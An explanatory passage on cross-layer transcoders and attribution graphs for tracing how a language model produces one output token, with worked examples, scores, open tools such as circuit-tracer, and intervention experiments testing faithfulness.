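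A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allows a feature to read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let **x**(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *E*(ℓ) the encoder matrix. The feature activations at that layer are

**a**(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) **x**(ℓ))

The features have a separate decoder matrix for each layer they write to. If *D*(*k*→ℓ) is the matrix from the features of layer *k* to the MLP output of layer ℓ, the prediction for that output is

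**ŷ**(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) **a**(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) **a**(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) **a**(ℓ)

At layer 3, for example, the prediction adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises the sum of two losses for all layers together:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖**ŷ**(ℓ) − **y**(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features of tanh(*c* · ‖**D**ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

Here **y**(ℓ) is the true MLP output, *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and ‖**D**ᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. The constant *c* controls how quickly the penalty levels off. Tanh rises almost linearly near zero and then flattens toward 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer than L1 to counting active features, and it shrinks strong activations less.

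Suppose three successive MLPs each add the same unit vector for Copenhagen at strength 3, and *c* is 1. Three separate features would each incur a penalty of tanh(3), or about 0.995, for a total of 2.99. One feature in the first layer can write the same vector to all three outputs. Its joined decoder vectors have length √3, so its penalty is tanh(5.2), which is almost exactly 1. The reconstruction is the same, and the penalty falls by two thirds. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the long chain with features in layer 1. The penalty also favors this replacement when the original model reaches its result in three real steps, and critics argue that CLTs therefore learn unfaithful circuits.

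### How often the replacement model agrees with the original

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by running the language model with the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. The embeddings, attention heads and unembedding stayed the same. They trained CLTs of several sizes for a research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest ones:

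| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |

The L0 figures count active features across the whole model. In the small model, which has MLPs in 17 of its layers, only about five features per layer are active on a typical token.

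For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took random passages from a public dataset and kept only those for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit excludes tokens that are too easy to be interesting, such as the end of a word that has only one possible ending.

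An agreement rate of 50% is far above chance, since a language model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. The rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better on this test than per-layer transcoders or a model whose weakly active neurons had been set to zero. The task is hard because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, but each layer of the replacement model receives input that already contains the errors of earlier layers.

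The figure doesn't mean that the CLT explains half of what the model does, mainly because two models can choose the same token for different reasons. The replacement model also kept all the original attention heads. And the original model was right on every test prompt, so the test can't show whether the replacement model would reproduce the original's mistakes. On the other hand, the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy. Some of the mismatches may also be minor, since a small error can change which token comes first when two are nearly tied.

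Half of the selected prompts is also too few for a method meant to explain any given answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At each layer and token position, they subtract the CLT's prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference, called the error term, back as a constant. If the true output is (2, 1) and the prediction is (1.7, 1.2), the error term is (0.3, −0.2). They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, and all activations and logits match the original model's exactly.

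The local model is built to guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A CLT that had learned nothing would also match, because the error terms would make up for everything it missed. The local model is useful only to the extent that features, rather than error terms, lead to the answer.

### The cost of the extra decoders

A CLT has as many encoder matrices as a set of per-layer transcoders but many more decoder matrices. In a model with *L* layers, the first layer's features have *L* decoder matrices, the second layer's have *L* − 1, and so on, for a total of *L*(*L* + 1)/2. The total is 153 for a 17-layer model, nine times as many as with per-layer transcoders, and 666 for a 36-layer model, 18.5 times as many.

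Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours. The second CLT would take about 18 times as long, partly because it trains on three times as many tokens.

With the same number of features, CLTs had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity than per-layer transcoders, and their features scored higher on automatic tests of interpretability. This comparison gives CLTs an advantage, because each of their features has more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute, where CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others, because they need far fewer features to perform equally well. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature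 Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which uses a CLT as one of its baselines, does not try to match parameter counts and reports running time instead.

So the main reason to use CLTs is that they give shorter, more readable chains, more than that they are much more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues say that per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can give useful results with the same procedure. They also suspect that CLTs might keep most of their benefit if all the features shared one transformation from each layer to the next, which would remove the need for so many decoders.

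### Open transcoders and newer training methods

Many researchers outside Anthropic use per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train and to find. Public sets exist for Gemma 3 (as part of Gemma Scope 2), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are really just neurons, uses all of these and public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers can also train their own. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training a TopK transcoder for every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. The loss improved little after about 4,000 steps.

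In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues made CLTs easier to train with a free software library, described in *CLT-Forge*. The library trains the CLT, labels its features automatically, and connects to Circuit-Tracer, an existing open tool for tracing how features interact. As a demonstration, they trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. The CLT has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the model itself.

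Much of *CLT-Forge* concerns memory. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP, which came to about 20 terabytes for this run. Storing each number in eight bits and compressing the files reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. The library also divides the features among the chips, and once few enough features are active, it computes with only their decoder vectors. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain 70 to 80% of the variance, similar to earlier CLTs. They still list the resources needed for training as a major limitation.

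In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and two universities changed how a CLT chooses its active features (*Cross-Layer TopK*). Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. For Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, a CLT with ten active features in every layer left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method ranks the features of all layers together by how much each would write, and keeps the top 360 for each token. Layer 16 then gets about 14 active features on average, and the last layer fewer than one.

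| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, ten in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from switching to TopK. Ranking the layers together lowers the error by only another half a point on average, though by more than a point in the hardest layers, and it makes the last nine layers slightly worse. JumpReLU might do better with a different penalty. Zhuo and colleagues found it very sensitive to the penalty's strength, and they penalized L0 rather than using the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues preferred.

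The gain in training speed may matter more. Exactly 360 features are active on every token, so the chips can exchange and decode only those. On 128 chips, this cut the time for a training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. The weights of the finished CLT are public.

Even with better selection and faster training, over a quarter of the variance remains unexplained, and adding features reduces that share slowly. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and found that each doubling lowered the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features.

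## Drawing a graph of how one prompt becomes one output token

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on one prompt, but a list of its active features doesn't show how they lead to the answer. In an attribution graph, the features are nodes and their contributions to one another are arrows, called edges. Ameisen and colleagues explain the procedure with an invented organisation. Their 18-layer model completed the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

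The model predicts these three letters as a single token, "dag", which is in lower case because a separate marker earlier in the text switches on capitals. The graph explains only this token, so a researcher who wants to explain a whole sentence needs a graph for every token in it.

### From one run to a set of nodes

Researchers first run the model on the prompt. From that run they build the local replacement model, which includes error terms and keeps the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed. For example, if a head at the final token took 60% of its content from "Digital" in the run, it still takes 60% from there whatever else changes. The graph therefore shows what content the heads moved, but not why they attended to those tokens.

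The graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node is one token of the prompt, such as "Digital".
- A feature node is one feature that is active at one token position. A feature that is active on both "Digital" and "Analytics" has two nodes.
- An error node is what the transcoders failed to reconstruct at one layer and position.
- An output node is the logit of a candidate next token, such as "dag".

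The graph usually has more than one output node. The open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, with a maximum of ten.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the replacement model explains the part of an MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce. A researcher tracing the answer backwards therefore can't follow a path past an error node.

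### What an edge measures

The edge from a feature node *s* to a later node *t* is

edge = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection in the local replacement model. If both nodes are at the same token, part of *w*ₛₜ is the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. The rest comes from paths through attention heads and depends on the attention weights for this prompt. If the nodes are at different tokens, every path between them runs through at least one head.

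Suppose a feature for the word "digital" has an activation of 2 on "Digital", and a feature at the final token promotes answers that start with D. One head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.6. The head's matrices turn the first feature's direction into a vector whose dot product with the second feature's encoder vector is 1.5. This path has a weight of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If a path through another head has a weight of −0.1, the total weight is 0.8 and the edge's value is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With a cross-layer transcoder, the total also includes paths from every layer that the first feature writes to before the second feature reads the residual stream.

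To find all of a node's incoming edges, the software makes one backward pass from that node through the local replacement model. Attribution patching uses the same kind of computation, but here the gradient gives the exact weight because no nonlinear steps lie in between. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly extend the graph from the nodes that seem to matter most, counting unexplored nodes as errors.

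### Why the edges add up exactly

A feature's input before its threshold is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, after rescaling. The stream is the sum of the token's embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs so far. In the local replacement model, each of these parts breaks down further:

1. Each MLP output is the sum of what the active features write to it, plus the error term.
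2. Each attention output is a weighted sum of earlier stream vectors, multiplied by fixed matrices. Those stream vectors are themselves sums of embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs.
3. Repeating this back to the first layer removes every attention output from the sum. What remains is a sum of embeddings, feature directions and error terms, each multiplied by fixed numbers and matrices.

The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. The feature's input is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier node, and each term is an edge. (Any constant biases in the model or the transcoder add a fixed amount.)

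Suppose the feature that promotes D receives 1.6 from the "digital" feature, 0.5 from another feature on the same word, 0.3 from the embedding of the final token and −0.4 from an error node. Its input is 2. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active with an activation of 2. Without the "digital" feature, its input would be 0.4 and it would be inactive. The edges sum exactly to the feature's input, but because of the threshold, removing a node can change the activation by more or less than the value of its edge.

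### Why an exact match can still be wrong

The local replacement model matches the original model's output and activations on the acronym prompt, but it may compute them differently. The neuron ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5) from the previous section shows how. When *a* and *b* are both 1, its output is 0.5. A transcoder could reproduce this with two features, one for each input, that each add 0.25, so the error term would be zero. But if *a* falls to 0, the neuron's output falls to 0 because it requires both inputs, while the transcoder's output falls only to 0.25 because the feature for *b* is still active.

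The same difference could arise with the acronym. An MLP might write "DA" only when it receives information about both "Digital" and "Analytics", while the graph shows two independent edges that happen to add up to the right total. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

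### How much each node matters

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to look at, researchers need a measure that includes indirect effects, because a feature for "digital" might have only a small edge to the "dag" logit but a large effect on it through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and then divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Here is a small graph for the acronym with invented numbers:

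- Feature P, active on "Digital", gets all its input from that token.
- Feature Q, at the final token, gets an edge of 4 from P and one of −2 from an error node. Its shares are 2/3 and 1/3.
- The "dag" logit gets an edge of 1 from P and one of 3 from Q. Its shares are 1/4 and 3/4.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from the token through P and Q to the logit has a strength of 1 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The matrix *A* contains the strengths of paths with one edge, *A*² those with two edges, and so on. The rows for the logit are:

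| Paths to the logit | Token | P | Q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge (*A*) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Two edges (*A*²) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three edges (*A*³) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths (*B*) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The influence matrix is the sum *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … There is a shortcut for computing it. Multiplying *I* + *A* + *A*² + … by *I* − *A* cancels every term except the identity matrix *I*, so the series equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹. Subtracting the *I* at its start gives

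*B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

P and Q both have an influence of 0.75, although P's direct edge to the logit is a third as large as Q's. When there are several output nodes, the software averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each edge. The error node in this example pushes Q down, but its influence is 0.25, the same as if it pushed Q up. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would reduce the error node's influence here from 0.25 to zero.

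### Replacement and completeness scores

All influence on the logit begins at nodes without inputs, which are either prompt tokens or errors. The replacement score is the share of this influence that begins at tokens. In the example, the score is 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 begins at the error node.

The completeness score gives partial credit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of nodes' incoming edges that come from features or embeddings rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the logit. In the example, none of the input to P or the logit comes from errors, and a third of the input to Q does. With weights of 0.75 for P, 0.75 for Q and 1 for the logit itself, the score is

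(0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 2.5 = 0.9

The same error node therefore costs 0.1 in completeness and 0.25 in replacement.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure the average length of the paths from tokens to the logit, weighting each path by its strength. The small graph has one path with two edges and a strength of 1/4, and one with three edges and a strength of 1/2, so the average is about 2.7 edges.

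They illustrate these measures with graphs for two other prompts, using transcoders with 10 million features:

| Prompt | Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

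Each figure comes from a single graph, so the exact values are weak evidence about other prompts. The direction of the difference is more reliable, because across 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, but by less each time.

The two kinds of transcoder have similar completeness scores, and path length probably explains much of the large difference in their replacement scores. If 80% of every node's input comes from sources other than errors, about 64% of the influence traced back over two steps avoids errors, but only 41% does over four steps. A method with shorter paths can therefore have a much higher replacement score even if it makes errors at about the same rate.

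However, a path may be short because the transcoder skips steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two concepts then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it, though easier to read.

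Neither score would reveal this, because both measure only how much of the graph comes from error nodes. The transcoder that replaced one neuron with two features had no error, so getting the mechanism wrong would not lower its scores. The scores also depend on the model and the prompts. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but this doesn't show that their transcoders are better than Anthropic's.

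### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues also use influence to decide which parts of the graph to delete. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recalculate influence and rank the remaining edges in the same way, keeping those that account for 98%. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence, so a large edge into a node with little influence scores low.

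This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges, while completeness falls by about 20%. To measure the loss, the researchers count deleted nodes as errors. They chose the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that a person can read. For another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the results were:

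| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. These results are again for one prompt. Graphs for longer or less regular prompts can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

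### Grouping nodes and reading the acronym graph

Many of the remaining nodes play nearly the same role. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences do not matter here because the acronym uses only the word's first letter, D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Researchers therefore group them into a supernode.

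Which features belong in a group depends on the prompt. The same three features might need separate groups if the model were choosing between "digital" and "DIGITAL". Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to explain. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Some groups include polysemantic features. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

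The strength of an edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the share of input that each feature in the target group gets from the source group. Each feature is weighted by the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose one feature gets half its input from the "Digital" group and none from its own group, while another gets 20% from "Digital" and 80% from its own group. Their weights are 1 and 0.2, so the edge strength is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.45. A plain average would be 0.35, because it would give full weight to the second feature, which gets most of its input from its own group.

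After grouping, the graph for "DAG" has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word lead to features at the final token that promote the word's first letter in the correct position. The "Digital" path leads to six features that promote an acronym starting with D, and the "Analytics" path leads to one that promotes A as the second letter. Another group promotes acronyms that start with "DA", and other features promote the full acronym "DAG". Each group also has a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads alone.

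The model also has to detect that it should write an acronym and that the N is already there. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, have positive edges to the logit. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the graph can't show this.

In the simplified diagram, the model appears to assemble the acronym from separate letters, which is plausible for a name it has not seen before. But this is an interpretation of a selected part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues label most features by hand, because they find human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. They also don't measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams explain, because they deliberately leave out necessary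 but uninteresting features. Neuronpedia does calculate completeness and replacement scores for simplified graphs, but these give credit only to features that someone has placed in a group, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

### Open software

Outside researchers can draw these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a library that two participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme developed with guidance from two of the original researchers. A user supplies a model, its transcoders and a prompt. The library calculates the edges, prunes the graph and opens it in an interactive display, where the user can label and group nodes and change features to test the result. The library loads the transcoders' large decoders from disk only when it needs them, so its memory use is close to that of the model alone. Hanna and colleagues used it on models with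 up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion.

The Dallas experiment was also repeated with Gemma 2 2B and a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. The graph again contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", so this result does not depend on Anthropic's models.

The *circuit-tracer* library now covers larger models. Its PyPI page lists a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the version described there includes at most 7,500 feature nodes in a graph. A long prompt can easily have more active features than that, so its graph may be incomplete even before pruning.

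Neuronpedia generates graphs for small models in a web browser, with no programming necessary. Gemma 2 2B also runs on the free chips of Google Colab, an online service for running code. Neuronpedia links to a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*. For Qwen3-1.7B, it offers graphs that include features learned for attention and information on why those features attend from one token to another. Draye and colleagues have built a simpler display that researchers can adapt more easily. Their example graph, for GPT-2 and the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77.

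### Automatic grouping

Even with these tools, a person may need one to two hours to label and group a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering nodes by their decoder vectors or their edges, but found no automatic method that produced all the groups they needed. Several newer methods use more information about the features or have a language model sort them.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups nodes by what they do on a set of related prompts. Its nodes are the model's own neurons, but the method also works with transcoder features. For each node, it calculates how much every prompt token contributes to the node's activation and how much the node contributes to each likely output token. This includes distant tokens, which researchers can miss when they read only the text around a strong activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain typical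 neurons only in the first three layers.

Two nodes count as similar only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. The researchers calculate one cosine similarity for the inputs and another for the outputs, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean of the two. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while 0.9 and −0.8 give zero. In the acronym graph, this should keep the features for "Digital" apart from those for "Analytics", since both promote "DAG" but respond to different words. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then groups the nodes.

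When the method formed 16 groups on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output token, compared with 14.4% for *k*-means, a simpler clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer groups, the method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which largely determines how detailed the explanation is.

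*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has a language model write prompts related to the original and groups features by how they respond to those prompts. It first keeps only the features that account for 95% of the influence, which typically cuts their number from between 600 and 5,000 to between 200 and 700.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler approach. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The same model then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

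They compared the results with 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B that people had grouped by hand. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it, or the five texts out of ten that activated one of its features:

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
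| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups look at least as coherent as the human ones, but the feature test favours them. GPT-5 mini formed them from feature descriptions, and the test measures how well those descriptions fit together. People may have grouped features that have different descriptions but play the same role on the prompt, and supernodes are meant to group such features.

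In a second test, closer to what researchers want from a graph, Patel and colleagues used 100 questions like the Dallas one. Their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them. GPT-5 mini was given the question, so it could have inferred that there should be a group for Texas. But suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, so they did affect the output of the model under study.

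The method ignores the edges, the layers and the token positions. In the acronym example, it can therefore use only a feature's description to tell whether the feature reads the D of "Digital" or writes a D at the end. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found by hand.

The method takes little compute, which may be most useful for finding graphs that deserve closer attention. Patel and colleagues grouped the graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had a stronger model choose ten for them to read, two of which they found interesting. One was for a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may already have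 been preparing to name a river, but the graph alone doesn't establish this.

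## Testing a graph by intervening on the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which can produce the same output as the original model on a prompt but compute it differently. An arrow in the graph for "DAG" from the features for "Group" to features that promote a final G is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress the "Group" features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph implies.

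### Constrained patching

Steering a single autoencoder feature means changing one vector at one layer. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers also have to decide where to change it. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. They choose a supernode, a range of layers and a new value for the features. The new value is usually the negative of the old one, so an activation of 2 becomes −2.
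3. They run the model again. Within the range, they replace each MLP output with the recorded output plus the change in what the features write there.
4. After the range, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual. The attention weights keep their recorded values throughout.
5. They compare the new activations of later supernodes, and the new output probabilities, with what the graph implies.

Keeping the attention weights fixed makes the test match the graph, which also treats them as fixed. But then neither can detect the influence a feature has by changing where a head attends.

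The recorded outputs in step 3 prevent double counting. Suppose the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 each add 1 unit of some concept to the residual stream, and layer 3 does so only in response to what layer 2 added. A CLT might represent both additions with one feature that writes 1 unit to each layer. If researchers subtract the feature's contribution at each layer while the model runs, layer 2 adds 0. Layer 3 then has nothing to respond to and also adds 0, so subtracting the feature's unit there leaves −1, which removes its effect at layer 3 twice. Constrained patching instead subtracts that unit from layer 3's recorded output of 1, which gives 0.

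The drawback is that the result depends on the range. A short range changes only part of what a feature writes. A long range suppresses some of the consequences researchers want to observe, because features inside the range may change their activations but the MLP outputs there can't respond. If the range included every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed in advance, and the experiment couldn't test how the MLPs respond. An alternative, iterative patching, includes these consequences by recalculating the features inside the range, but it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations, so errors can accumulate.

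Some agreement between the experiment and the graph is nearly guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. With attention fixed, A's contribution reaches B through the same linear connections that researchers used to calculate the edge. Suppressing A must therefore lower the input to B, and if the intervention's range ends at the layer B reads from, the change matches the edge exactly. The effects on C and the token are the informative results, because they have to pass through the original model's MLPs.

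### Suppressing parts of the acronym

In the unmodified 18-layer model, "DAG" has a probability of 99% after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". When Ameisen and colleagues set the "Group" features to the negative of their values, the probability of "DAG" fell to 1%. The most likely continuation became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The model still wrote acronyms containing "DA", but mostly without the G, so "Group" does affect the last letter, at least roughly as the graph shows. The graph doesn't explain why the most likely continuation was "ADA", which puts an A before the D.

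Suppressing the features for each of the other words likewise weakened the features that promote its initial. Suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the group that promotes acronyms starting with "DA", as expected if that group combines information from both words.

In the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through intermediate groups at layer 13 and later. If so, suppressing them should work best when the range of layers ends before layer 13, so that the intermediate groups can still change in response. Ameisen and colleagues varied the end of the range and found this pattern. This test is more demanding than checking whether the answer changes, because a wrong account of where the intermediate steps occur would probably have given a different pattern.

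Other parts of the graph were harder to confirm. At the usual strength, suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter, or the one that promotes "DA", hardly changed the output. The first group contains only one feature and acts on the output indirectly. It had a visible effect only when the researchers set it to minus five times its original value.

Such large steering factors are a warning sign. If the features in a graph were the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should remove their contribution, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples to change the answer meaningfully. When they added features that had been inactive on the prompt, they often needed activations well above the features' usual range. They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture only part of the mechanism. For example, some of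 the same information may reach the output through error terms or through layers outside the intervention's range.

That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence. A transcoder feature never has a negative activation in normal use, so a large negative value can give later layers a vector unlike any they usually receive. An experiment that sets a feature to minus five times its original activation shows that the feature's direction can affect the answer, but not that the feature contributed much at its ordinary strength.

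Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They changed whole groups of features at once and mainly checked whether later groups became stronger or weaker. Graphs are more precise than this check, since every edge has a number.

### How closely effects match the graph

To test graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in graphs for 20 prompts. Of three measures, a feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths, best predicted how much ablating the feature changed the output. The feature's direct edge to the logit was the next best predictor, followed by its activation. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

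They then compared, across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one with the relative change in the later one's activation after the ablation. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Few pairs had high influence but no effect, or a large effect but no influence.

The correlation is fairly strong, but it compares only rankings, which can agree even when the predicted sizes are wrong. It also uses absolute values, so it does not distinguish a feature that strengthens another from one that weakens it. Since direct effects are nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph, pairs with strong direct edges may account for part of the correlation.

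A third experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same change in that model and in the original, with attention fixed in both, and compared the effects on the activation vectors in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

If the true response has length 1 and the predicted response has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, the squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, with the minimum reached when the prediction has the best possible length. An error of 0.4 is close to this minimum, so one layer after the change, the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right and most of the error is in the direction.

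The errors grow over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause this. In the original model, each layer rescales its input vector, so if a change makes the vector longer, the layer scales it down more. The local replacement model keeps the old factor, so it doesn't counteract the growth.

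Predictions are therefore reasonably good a few layers ahead but much worse many layers ahead. This is a problem for graphs because their long chains make them interesting, but the direct effects cannot confirm those chains. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their accounts may be accurate at a coarse level but have much room to improve.

### Learning a mechanism the model does not have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can lead a transcoder to a wrong mechanism, using a small example in which he knew the right one in advance. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles every number separately, using

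|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on varied examples learned these same units. Olah then repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises this input and writes out the whole answer. The three ordinary features for the first three numbers stopped activating on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaces three. But the original network processes that input in the same way as any other.

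An intervention that lowers the first input from 1 to 0.9 would reveal the difference. In the original network, only the first output would fall. The memorising feature responds to the sum of the three inputs, so its activation would fall and lower all three outputs.

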